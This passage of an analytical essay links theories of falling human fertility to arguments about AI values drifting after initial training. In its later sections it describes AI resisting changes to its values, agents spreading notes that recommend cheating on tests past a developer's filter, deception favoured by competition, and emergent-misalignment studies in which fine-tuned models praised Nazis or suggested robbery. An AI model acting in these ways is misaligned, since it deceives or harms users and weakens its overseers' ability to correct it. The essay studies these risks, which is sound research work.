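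The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2025) give more weight to changed values in rich countries. According to Gobbi and colleagues, they attribute the decline in fertility to rising childlessness among generations whose priorities shifted away from parenthood. The theory that parents have fewer children to invest more in each does not easily explain childlessness, because a couple who want to invest heavily can still have one child. But some childless people wanted children and did not find a partner in time. Without evidence that priorities changed before fertility fell, and that they changed among people with similar jobs and housing, "shifting priorities" may just be a name for the part of the decline that measured costs do not explain.

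### Does culture matter more later on?

The weak effect of friends in Ethiopia and the strong effects in Poland seem to support Colleran's suggestion that low fertility may begin for one reason and spread for another. Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, followed both phases in one Maya community in Mexico. A paved road reached the community in the early 2000s, bringing wage work and access to hospitals, where doctors offered women sterilization after a birth.

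Women who were already over 40 when the road opened had 6.8 children on average. Those in their thirties had 5.9, but this difference could be due to chance. Family size varied much more among the younger group. Seventeen of them chose sterilization, after an average of 6.8 births, so they used it to avoid very large families rather than to have small ones. Economic conditions already mattered for this group. In households where at least half the adults did wage work, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 34 per cent lower.

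Women who were in their twenties when the road opened had 3.0 children on average. Sixteen of the 17 mothers among them chose sterilization, mostly after three to five births, and neither schooling nor wage work predicted who had fewer children. We would expect this lack of difference if smaller families had become normal for everyone. But the group contained 22 women, too few to rule out a continuing economic effect. Hospital staff also often encouraged the operation.

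The contrast between Ethiopia and Poland is also less informative because the studies used different methods. Only the researchers in Ethiopia knew which friends had adopted contraception first, and their stricter method might have found a weaker effect in Poland too. In Matlab, two studies of the same population during its fertility decline reached different conclusions about what mattered most.

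France seems to have followed the opposite sequence. Gobbi and colleagues argue that secularization and new inheritance laws first lowered the floor on fertility there, and that industrialization drove the later decline. They also cite evidence that longer life expectancy reduces fertility only after a transition has begun. On this view, culture matters early because it restrains couples, and copying may matter more later, when there are more small families to copy.

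## Whether culturally spread low fertility can last

Once everyone who is open to having a small family has one, the people who still have large families will contribute a disproportionate share of the next generation. If their children resemble them, each generation will contain a larger share of people who want large families. On this argument, low fertility cannot last, however persuasive the idea of small families was at first.

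In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, the economists Collins and Page (2018) note that 8.8 per cent of people born in Denmark in 1968–69 had four or more siblings, but these people accounted for 15.1 per cent of the births to the whole group by the end of 1994. The group was only about 26 by then, so the difference may be partly because people from large families start having children earlier.

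### New ways of life as a brake on selection

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what happens after a low-fertility lifestyle appears. Their model distinguishes preferences, which people learn from their parents, from the lifestyles they adopt. Someone may be inclined towards a small family but have a large one because nobody around them lives differently. According to Colleran, the model starts with 80 per cent of people having this latent preference for low fertility. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, these people copy it from their peers or parents, and births fall quickly.

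The simpler of two models has only one such lifestyle, and children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences. The minority who prefer large families then make up a larger share of each generation until they dominate the population and fertility recovers.

The more complex model allows children to differ from their parents and to have several preferences that affect fertility. New lifestyles can then appeal to people who resisted the earlier ones. Kolk and colleagues conclude that today's low fertility may persist if new lifestyles keep appearing rapidly.

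Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who adopt a low-fertility lifestyle have 1.5 children and everyone else has three. Also suppose that couples share the same preferences, all children inherit them, and each new lifestyle appeals to 80 per cent of people, whether or not they resisted the earlier ones.

| Generations since the first lifestyle appeared | Average children, one lifestyle only | Average children, a new lifestyle every two generations |
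|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 1.59 |

Fertility rises above replacement within two generations if there is only one lifestyle, but it never does if a new lifestyle appears every two generations, even though selection favours large families throughout.

The weak point is the assumption that people who resisted one lifestyle are as likely as anyone else to adopt the next. A couple who had five children despite television, contraception and two careers may also resist whatever comes next. Collins and Page similarly argue that in rich countries, child mortality is already close to zero, people have almost complete control over their fertility, and nearly as many women as men have paid jobs. To lower fertility, a new lifestyle would therefore have to differ from those that the growing part of the population has already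 resisted. They suggest virtual reality, if it became attractive enough to change how people interact.

French fertility began to fall about nine generations ago and is still below replacement. Either selection for large families has been weak, or new reasons to have small families have offset it.

### How closely children resemble their parents

Selection can restore high fertility only if people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Researchers measure this with the correlation between the number of children people have and the number their parents had. If family sizes vary equally in both generations, a correlation of 0.2 means that people whose parents had two more children than average will tend to have 0.4 more than average themselves.

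The demographer Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, collected estimates from many populations:

| Population | Correlation |
|---|---|
| England, mid-sixteenth to mid-nineteenth century | 0.02 |
| Utah, women born 1840–99 | 0.09 |
| Ireland, around 1900 | 0.17 |
| United States, 1920s and 1930s | 0.11 |
| Britain, 1920s and 1930s | 0.19 |
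| British and American surveys, 1976 and 1987–88 | Mostly 0.15 to 0.20 |

Before couples limited births, the size of a family depended largely on health, age at marriage and luck, so parents had little influence on how many children their own children had. The correlation between the family sizes of parents and children grew during the demographic transition, when family size became more of a choice. Murphy also analysed newer surveys of 46 populations in 28 countries and found that the correlation was still positive but no longer rising. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, after adjustment for social and economic factors.

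A correlation of 0.2 between the family sizes of parents and children leaves most of the variation unexplained. Many people from large families have small ones, which slows selection considerably. Differences in education between families do not seem to account for the correlation, but Kolk notes in *The causal effect of an additional sibling on completed fertility* that researchers know little about what does. It could be genes, upbringing or both.

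### Heritability and the world's population

Collins and Page emphasize genes. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical with fraternal twins. In rich countries, estimates for fertility mostly range from 0.2 to 0.4. Among Danish women, the heritability of fertility was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

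Genes can still affect how many children people have, even though selection should long ago have removed those that lead to fewer, because a changed environment can give old genetic differences a new effect. For example, a strong desire for children may have made little difference when sex usually led to babies, but it matters a great deal when people can choose. Twin studies also usually find that the home environment siblings share explains less of the variation in family size than genes do. This finding fits poorly with theories in which people learn family size from their parents, but it is less of a problem for theories in which they learn it from teachers, friends and celebrities.

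To predict how fertility will change, Collins and Page use a formula from animal breeding. Over one generation, average fertility changes by

Δf = h²·(θ − f)

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in, and h² is heritability. θ is larger than f because large families contain more children. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two. But three-quarters of the children come from three-child families, so the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would have 2.15 children per woman.

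Collins and Page applied this to countries that had completed the transition and otherwise used the United Nations' method of 2017, which assumes that fertility in those countries settles around a long-term average. Their median projections differ considerably from the standard ones by the end of the century:

| Projection | Standard method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
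| European fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | About 800 million |

These figures depend heavily on Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one child more than f. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility then tends to rise by 0.3 children every generation without limit, whatever level it starts from. In many rich countries, family sizes cluster more closely around two than a Poisson distribution implies, so the gap between θ and f is smaller and the rise would be slower. The measured correlations between parents and children also point to a slower rise, of 0.15 to 0.2 children per generation if θ is one child above f.

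Predictions of a recovery in fertility have so far not been borne out. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. Nordic fertility has since fallen considerably. By 2024 the world rate had already dropped to 2.2, about the level that Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. Selection could still be raising fertility while other changes lower it faster. Collins and Page acknowledge that new lifestyles or other shocks could delay the recovery. Such changes can easily outweigh an upward pressure of a few tenths of a child per generation. South Korea's fertility rate, for example, fell by half a child in the eight years to 2023.

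### Why large families may not be enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object to the argument itself. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and that a share p of those daughters go on to have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

p·F < 1

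A group with three children per woman, or 1.5 daughters, shrinks if fewer than two-thirds of the children keep its way of life. High fertility and a clear resemblance between parents and children are therefore not enough to make a population grow.

Some people from small families may also go on to have large ones. In an example by Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80 per cent of whom become high-fertility women. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. In the long run about three-quarters of women are in the high-fertility group, yet the population shrinks by just over 1 per cent per generation.

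High-fertility groups may also stop having so many children. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by the age of 30 was falling in all but two of 48 mostly poorer countries. In India it fell in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Among both religious and non-religious American women, completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent between those born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

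This is a good reply to the claim that selection must restore population growth, but growth could still return. Most of the groups in these comparisons are large and open to outside influence, and a single small group that maintains high fertility and retains its children as members could eventually outgrow all of them.

### The Amish and the Hutterites

The best-known candidate is the Amish, a Christian group in North America who live mostly in rural communities and avoid much modern technology. Their population has grown from perhaps 6,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today, almost entirely through births, and doubles about every 20 years. Amish women have long had around six children on average, and roughly 85 per cent of young people choose to join the church as adults.

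Those round figures are enough to explain the growth of the Amish. Women who have six children have three daughters on average, and if 85 per cent stay, p·F is about 2.5. At that fertility, the Amish would keep growing as long as more than a third of their children stayed.

Amish customs also block most of the routes by which small families spread elsewhere. Children usually leave school at about 14, after eight years in small schools run by the community. In 1972, the US Supreme Court upheld their right to leave this early. Most Amish homes have no television or internet connection, and young people do not need a degree to gain status in the community. An Amish girl therefore comes across few teachers, managers or fictional characters with only one child. Colleran suggests that in such closed groups, different people give a young woman much the same information about childbearing, so she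 has little reason to act differently from her parents.

The correlation between parents' and children's family size was nevertheless low among the nineteenth-century Amish, at 0.09 for wives' parents and 0.07 for husbands' parents. The correlation only measures whether some Amish families are consistently larger than others. If every family follows the same norm, the group can pass on high fertility very reliably with almost no correlation within it. Surveys of whole countries could therefore miss the groups that matter most for the long run.

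The Hutterites are harder to reconcile with the theory that isolation preserves high fertility. They belong to the same Anabaptist tradition but live in colonies that share property, so parents don't bear the cost of each child alone. In the mid-twentieth century, Hutterite women had about ten children on average, so the Princeton researchers used them as the benchmark for marital fertility. By the end of the century that number had roughly halved, as women married later and more of them used contraception or sterilization. It fell even though the colonies still ran their own religious life and restricted outside media.

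This decline suggests that a group can keep most of its members and its separate identity while its views on family size change. Hutterite family size fell even though it ran in families more than in most populations, with correlations of 0.31 for sons and 0.23 for daughters. But five children is still far above replacement. If four in five of them stayed, the population would double every generation.

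Whether either group will raise national fertility depends on what happens over a very long time. The Amish make up about 0.1% of the United States population and, at their present growth rate, would need around 200 years to match the country's current population. Their fertility could fall well before then, since English fertility fell from about five children per woman to two in 60 years. A much larger Amish population would also have trouble finding enough farmland and staying apart from everyone else. It seems more likely that some high-fertility groups will persist than that any particular one will keep growing at today's rate.

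### Hanson on weaker selection among cultures

Robin Hanson considers selection among whole cultures rather than among families. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* contrasts two explanations for the fall in fertility during a time of peace and plenty. The first is that habits that once helped people reproduce now hinder reproduction. Hanson lists nine examples, including pensions that replace children as security in old age, media that show high-status lives in detail, and a taste for freedom that children restrict. The second is that cultural evolution has become much weaker over the last few centuries, so harmful norms survive longer.

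Selection among cultures works when there are many of them and the unsuccessful ones disappear. A farming society whose norms led to too few children might once have lost its land to a neighbour or copied the neighbour's customs. Today there are fewer cultures, they borrow heavily from one another, and wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of most mistakes. Hanson argues that when selection is weak, cultures are slower to correct habits that no longer work, and their norms can change at random or revert to older natural inclinations, even where this is harmful.

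Fertility has fallen almost everywhere, which misfiring habits explain much better than random drift, since drift would be expected to raise fertility in some cultures and lower it in others. If the decline is a mistake, weak selection could still explain why no large society has corrected it.

Hanson also estimates that a healthy process would correct such errors about 5.5 times faster, so that a change which once took 50 years now takes 275. He got this figure by asking five AI language models to guess and taking a middle value, so it is not evidence.

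One reader replied that plenty of groups still have many children, so some cultures are outcompeting others, which is the selection Hanson says is missing. The Amish are evidence for this objection. It is compatible with Hanson's view if such groups take centuries to matter, but then he and the critics agree that this selection happens and disagree mainly about its speed.

Selection among cultures may also be strong without favoring high fertility. Colleran presents a hypothesis in which groups compete for development, resources and immigrants. A rich country with low fertility can attract workers from abroad, and other countries may copy its schools and laws along with its family size. Its culture would then succeed even as its native population shrank.

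### Ideas that spread at the expense of births

The memetic reply goes further by treating memes as having interests of their own. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for an idea or habit that spreads by imitation, much as a gene spreads by reproduction. Its "interests" are a metaphor, meaning that ideas become common because they are good at getting copied, whether or not they benefit the people who hold them.

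On this view, cultural evolution helps memes spread even when they reduce people's genetic reproduction. Some parasites sterilize the animals they infect, which leaves the animals with more energy to feed the parasites. Similarly, someone who has no children because of a belief or an ambition has more time to pass it on to others. Boyd and Richerson's game between genes and culture has the same logic.

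The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and depended on converts and adopted children. When these became scarce, the sect dwindled to a handful of people. Its decline suggests that an idea that prevents births can last only while it spreads to other people's children. Low-fertility societies still have many people it can spread to, because they receive immigrants and most couples have at least one child, but that number would shrink if fertility fell this low everywhere.

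The concept of memes adds little to models of cultural transmission unless it helps predict which ideas will spread, because almost any widespread belief looks like a successful meme in hindsight.

### Error or considered choice

Hanson calls low fertility maladaptive because it reduces the number of descendants, but people have no obligation to maximize their genetic fitness. A couple who want two children, have two and are happy with that have not made a mistake by their own standards. Arenberg and colleagues stress that preferences, intentions and contraception shape human fertility in a way not seen in other animals.

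This objection is convincing for the fall from six children to two, which gave many women better health and more control over their lives. It is less convincing for fertility far below two. Surveys in rich countries usually find that people's ideal number of children is around two or slightly more, which is higher than the average number they have. One 30-year-old reader told Hanson that they wanted children, and that his list of causes perfectly matched their reasons for not having any.

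People can also be wrong about what they will want. In *Future Fertility*, Hanson describes women who were sure they did not want children but changed their minds about a decade later, when it may have been too late for some of them. But a later wish for children is not necessarily wiser than an earlier wish not to have them, and many childless people never regret it.

Low fertility may not last even when people have good reasons for choosing it, because those people leave fewer children who could be persuaded by the same reasons. It can persist if each new generation also chooses small families, including the children of parents who chose larger ones.

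## What a second learning process in humans implies about AI values

Falling birth rates have become a standard example in arguments about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that people compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, although natural selection favoured whoever passed on their genes. They expect that an AI that cared about friendliness only as much as people care about their genes would eventually find an equivalent of birth control and pursue something no human would recognize as friendliness.

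That warning is about what training produces. The cultural accounts of fertility decline suggest a separate worry about what happens afterwards. An AI could have good values at the end of initial training, which is all the training it receives before its developer first releases it, and lose them through later learning. The argument has five steps:

1. Evolution gave humans drives that usually served their genetic fitness.
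2. Cultural learning then changed what people pursue.
3. It kept whatever spread, even where fitness fell.
4. AI systems will also go on learning after initial training, under criteria their developers did not choose.
5. Good behaviour at the end of initial training is therefore weak evidence about later behaviour.

Yudkowsky has come close to this version himself. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) quotes an earlier essay in which he lists several changes that separated human behaviour from reproduction, including contraception and the fact that people "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution".

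### What evolution selected for

The first premise requires only that human drives usually led to surviving children, not that people ever wanted to spread their genes, which hardly anyone believes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether you would agree to die if something made from your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. A person who cared only about genetic fitness would agree at once. A commenter on the essay adds that evolutionary psychologists stopped describing people as fitness maximizers in the late 1980s and began to describe separate adaptations for things that had usually correlated with fitness, such as food, mates and offspring.

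Sotala goes further and argues that evolution never had fitness as its target. Suppose someone breeds moths for a light colour, starting with 120 copies of a gene for light wings and 80 copies of a gene for dark ones. The breeder chooses which moths mate, and the next generation has 5,400 copies of the light gene and 2,600 of the dark one. A gene's fitness is its new number of copies divided by its old number, which gives 45 for the light gene and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder selected for colour, and these figures measure how strongly that selection favoured light moths.

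The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Soot from English factories once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later favoured light ones again. Sotala therefore expects people to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children, and finds that they mostly do. AI developers can keep their training criterion constant, so he takes the human case as weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was trained to have.

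One reader replied that natural selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, rather than colours at random, so survival and reproduction were the constant target. That seems right about moths, but the first premise holds either way.

What counts as success can also become unclear when circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, prevents all illness and lengthens healthy life. They expect most parents would welcome it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that passing on traits is the same thing as propagating genes, whatever material carries the traits. The history of life can't settle this, because DNA and inherited bodily traits always went together. AI developers have a similar problem if two descriptions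 of good behaviour agree in every training example, because the examples can't show which one the AI should follow where the descriptions differ.

A bolder objection is that evolution succeeded. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimates that, by number of gene copies, humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually turned a species away from reproduction, we would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out, and we don't.

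Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to total numbers. For example, a gene could make its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. It would spread through the whole species even if the species then went extinct. Cannell replies that the exact measure of success doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one.

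Humans have multiplied enormously, as Cannell says, but much of that growth came during the demographic transition, so the current population is weak evidence about the effect of low fertility. The missing ruins are also weak evidence if very few species ever became intelligent enough to leave any. A developer also wants an AI to behave well, which is different from wanting it to become numerous. The same problem affects a looser version of the argument, in which natural selection favours whatever lasts and humans may last a very long time. Applied to AI, that version predicts systems that are good at persisting, whether or not they do what people want.

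### Three readings of low fertility

The second premise says that culture changed what people pursue. Low fertility supports it only on one of three readings.

| Reading | What happened to people | A comparable case in an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same drives, new environment | They still want sex and comfort, but these no longer lead to large families | An assistant has always sought its users' approval, and its new users prefer flattery to honest answers |
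| Same drives, new currency | They still want respect, but a degree now earns more of it than a sixth child | An assistant that seeks high scores finds out that a new grader rewards longer answers |
| Changed values | They learned to care more about careers or independence than about children | An assistant that cared about accuracy learns to care about pleasing users instead |

Value drift is a change in an agent's values after the process that first shaped them has ended. Only the last row describes it. In the other two, the agent wants the same things as before but gets them in a different way. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, explains the distinction with orange juice. If you learn that the shop has run out, you expect less from a trip there, but you like orange juice as much as before.

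The difference affects what a developer can find by testing. An assistant that seeks approval whatever the consequences already has this flaw at release, and its developer might find it by testing the assistant with enough kinds of user. But tests at release can't detect a value that the assistant acquires later.

Sotala argues that people's drives stayed the same while their environment changed. He says people have always limited their families, and that foragers did so by infanticide when they could not carry or feed another child. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On his account, evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them that depends on culture and surroundings, and modern conditions have shifted the weights.

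This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people began to limit births only when contraception became available. It explains the whole decline less well, because births fell in French-speaking villages in Belgium well before they fell in neighbouring Dutch-speaking villages with similar conditions. Sotala could say that the neighbours' customs are part of the environment, but then almost any change in values would count as old desires with new weights.

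The human evidence doesn't clearly favour either reading. Richer couples in South Korea have larger families, which suggests a fixed drive that people now satisfy in a new way. But some immigrants' daughters in the United States also have larger families, and this suggests a value that outlasted the conditions that rewarded it.

The readings can also overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to the supermarket only for the groceries, makes the trip a hundred times and then misses the route after moving away. Similarly, a woman might start studying to earn respect and end up loving her subject more than the respect. The supplement describes this as typical of people, who do not separate means from ends as neatly as decision theory does. If AI systems are similar, enough repetition could turn a harmless change of means into a change of values.

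Another difficulty is that the values changed between generations rather than within one person's life. A woman born in 1990 who never wanted six children grew up in a different environment from her great-grandmother and learned different values from the start. In AI terms, the two women correspond to separate training runs, not to one model that changed after release. The human case is therefore a better guide to successive models that learn partly from one another than to a single model that stays in use.

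Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example than fertility of change within one lifetime. Some people who saw no reason to care about slavery came to think that it mattered. That seems to be value drift in the strict sense, and most people today would call it an improvement.

### Why the second process had so much influence on humans

As for the third premise, the cultural transmission models show that a trait can spread while reducing births if it gains enough converts. They don't show that culture keeps whatever spreads regardless of what people want. Parents adopted vaccination and clean water because they wanted their children to live, and evolved desires like this influence which practices catch on. The premise is safer as the weaker claim that a practice didn't have to increase fitness to spread.

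The most detailed objection to comparing evolution with AI training concerns why culture became so powerful. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Human culture opened a way to pass some of the learning on. If it preserved just one ten-thousandth of those adjustments, it would still accumulate about 100,000 steps for every generation of natural selection. (This is a rough comparison, because it treats an adjustment in one brain and a generation of selection as equal steps.)

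Unlike evolution, AI developers keep what a model learns, because training stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a system that learned billions of times faster than the training that produced it, towards a goal that left out what the developer wanted, and then let it run unsupervised. Nobody would choose to do that, so on this view evolution gives us no reason to expect the same outcome from AI.

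This is a strong objection to the claim that AI capabilities must suddenly leap ahead of AI values as human capabilities leapt ahead of fitness. It is a weaker objection to the argument about later learning, which needs only a second learning process that follows a different criterion for long enough. Most AI models also resemble animals without culture, in that what a model works out during a conversation is lost unless somebody stores it or trains on it. Persistent memory and training on earlier models' output would both preserve what models work out and pass it on, as culture does for humans.

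People who make this objection accept that such channels are riskier. They expect the risk to be manageable because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. But they say the effects of training models on other models' output are harder to predict over many rounds.

### Who chooses what an AI learns later

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training a model for a task by gradient descent, the method that adjusts its parameters, is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose what to select for, and they tend to get it. The comparison fits initial training well, but a breeder who has produced a line of calm dogs has no control over what each dog learns from its new owner, and the fourth premise is about the period after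 initial training.

Some learning after release, such as further training by the developer, follows the developer's criteria. The premise fails for that learning unless the criteria are badly designed. The premise is more plausible where AI systems keep notes between tasks, copy methods from other systems, or write text that later models are trained on. In those cases a habit can spread because it is easy for other systems to reuse, without anyone deciding that it should.

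Suppose, with invented numbers, that many AI agents share notes on how to do their work. In each round, copying multiplies the number of ordinary notes by 1.1, and the developer's filter then deletes 5 per cent of them. Notes that recommend cheating on tests save effort, so agents copy them more. Copying multiplies their number by 1.4, and the filter then deletes 20 per cent. Each round therefore leaves 1.045 times as many ordinary notes and 1.12 times as many cheating notes. The cheating notes would grow from 1 per cent of the total to about half in 66 rounds, even though the filter deletes them at four times the rate of ordinary notes. To stop their share from growing, the filter would have to delete just over 25 per cent of them each round. Cheating notes spread under the same condition as small families in the models of fertility, which is that the gain from copying exceeds the loss.

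Competition could also impose a selection criterion that no developer chose. If companies and armed forces keep whichever AI systems bring them the greatest advantage, deceptive systems could become common because deception works. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can help us understand advanced AI, Boudry and Friederich argue that an alien species that evolved would plausibly share some human vices, such as a hunger for power, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and favours cooperation only under specific conditions. Optimists reply that the comparison doesn't apply to AI because people create it, which is fair as long as people also decide which later changes to keep.

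An AI might resist changes to its values. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because improved AIs would threaten the originals much as smarter-than-human AIs would threaten humans. An AI that reasoned this way would presumably also try to stop later learning from changing its goals. Cultural evolution met no such resistance, because people often welcome changes in what they care about.

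Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI goals to become stable eventually. An AI judges possible changes to itself by its current goals, so one that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would keep that goal because it leads to tall cheesecakes. But they think small accidents could send an AI in very different directions before then. They know several people who trace their whole outlook to a thought they had on a particular day at around age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. They add in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI that wants to change itself might not want the changes people would like.

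If these predictions are right, an AI that left initial training with good, stable values would help protect them, but an AI with bad values would protect those too. Either AI would first have to notice that its values were changing. People who copy an admired career can end up with small families without choosing to, and an AI that adopted a convenient working method might similarly not realize that the method was changing its values.

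### How much good behaviour at release tells us

In the discussion below his essay, Sotala accepts a weak version of the warning from evolution, which says that behaviour may move away from its original purpose by some unknown amount when the context changes. He rejects the strong version, which says that behaviour will by default move so far that the purpose becomes unrecognizable.

Human fertility fits the weak version better. A survey he cites found that only 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children. People still love their children and go to great trouble for them. The main change is that they have fewer.

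Soares does not find this partial survival reassuring. He thinks an AI whose goals included goodness only to the extent that human values include genetic fitness would create a future with little good in it, because small mismatches grow when a powerful agent pursues its goals to extremes. Whether that happens depends on how far the AI pursues its goals and what else it wants, and we can't settle either question from human birth rates.

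The conclusion also applies much more to some AI systems than to others. For a model that its developer never changes and that keeps no memory, good behaviour in realistic tests is fairly strong evidence of how it will behave later in similar conditions. The same test results are much weaker evidence for a system that learns from other systems for months. We can't estimate how much weaker from the decline in fertility, because although most countries went through it, they copied one another and so aren't independent trials.

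### Whether low fertility shows that drives stay moderate

Low fertility also features in a more hopeful argument. People have gained enormous wealth and power over the last two centuries and have not used them to have as many children as possible. Even before then, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, as Yudkowsky and Soares note while making a different point. If human drives stayed moderate as people became so powerful, an AI with slightly wrong drives might also be content with a moderate amount of whatever it wanted.

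If people have few children because they copy others, their low fertility doesn't show that their desire for children is moderate. Suppose a couple could afford eight children and would enjoy having them, but stop at two because everyone they respect has two. The norm is strong enough that their behaviour doesn't reveal how many children they would have without it, so nobody has tested whether the desire itself is moderate.

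The argument is no stronger if people's drives stayed the same. If they wanted sex and status all along, the number of children is the wrong thing to measure. They have not been moderate in pursuing status, as the competition over tutoring in South Korea shows.

Many couples seem to stop because they have all the children they want, as we would expect if the drive to have children were moderate. But the number they want seems to be largely learned, as the large families of the Amish suggest. Powerful people who lived before the small-family norm are a fairer test. They typically had more children than others, but few seem to have tried to have as many as possible. That is some evidence of a built-in limit, although marriage customs and inheritance rules must also have restrained many of them.

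An AI that learned from human writing might also learn human moderation. It would then be moderate for the same reason as the couple with two children, and later learning from less moderate sources could undo that moderation.

### Differences between people and AI systems

Developers have several advantages that evolution lacked. They know what behaviour they want, can examine a model's parameters for signs of what it has learned, and can run copies of it through thousands of situations before anyone relies on it. If a model changes for the worse, they can retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Natural selection works only through some people leaving more descendants than others, which takes many generations to have much effect. Developers' advantages help only if they notice a harmful change in time and are willing to act on it, perhaps by withdrawing a system that earns them money.

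Other differences make AI systems more vulnerable. Cultural learning left human genes almost untouched, so a child adopted into a different society starts with much the same drives as its ancestors had. But further training changes the parameters that hold a model's original values and can overwrite those values. Learning that stays in a separate memory is safer in this respect, because the developer can delete the memory and still have the original model.

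AI systems can also copy faster and more exactly than people. A small-family norm took decades to cross Europe, and each person who adopted it understood it a little differently. A software update can reach every copy of a model within hours and change each one in the same way. A correction can spread just as quickly, so whether speed does more harm or good depends largely on how soon somebody notices the problem.

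Exact copying also removes variety. If every copy of a model receives the same update, there is no equivalent of the Amish, who kept their high fertility, unless the developer has saved the old version.

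## How AI values change after initial training: the evidence

When an AI model starts to behave differently, its values may have changed, or it may only be responding to new circumstances. Researchers can't observe a model's values directly, so they infer them from its behaviour. It makes sense to say its values have changed if the new behaviour appears in situations unlike the one that produced it and continues after its cause is gone. If a misleading message caused the new behaviour, and the old behaviour returns as soon as someone deletes that message, then the model's behaviour changed but its values did not.

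### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The misalignment therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about an assistant that would write such code unasked.

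In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They then asked each model 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wrong answers in every field had this kind of effect, and correct answers did not.

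They found the same result when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. This makes it less likely that the first models had only copied the style of badly behaved text, because o3-mini had no such text to copy.

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, quotations from morally questionable characters activate it. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four openly available models and produced misaligned answers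 up to 62 per cent of the time. On this account, fine-tuning mainly brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate, rather than teaching it new values.

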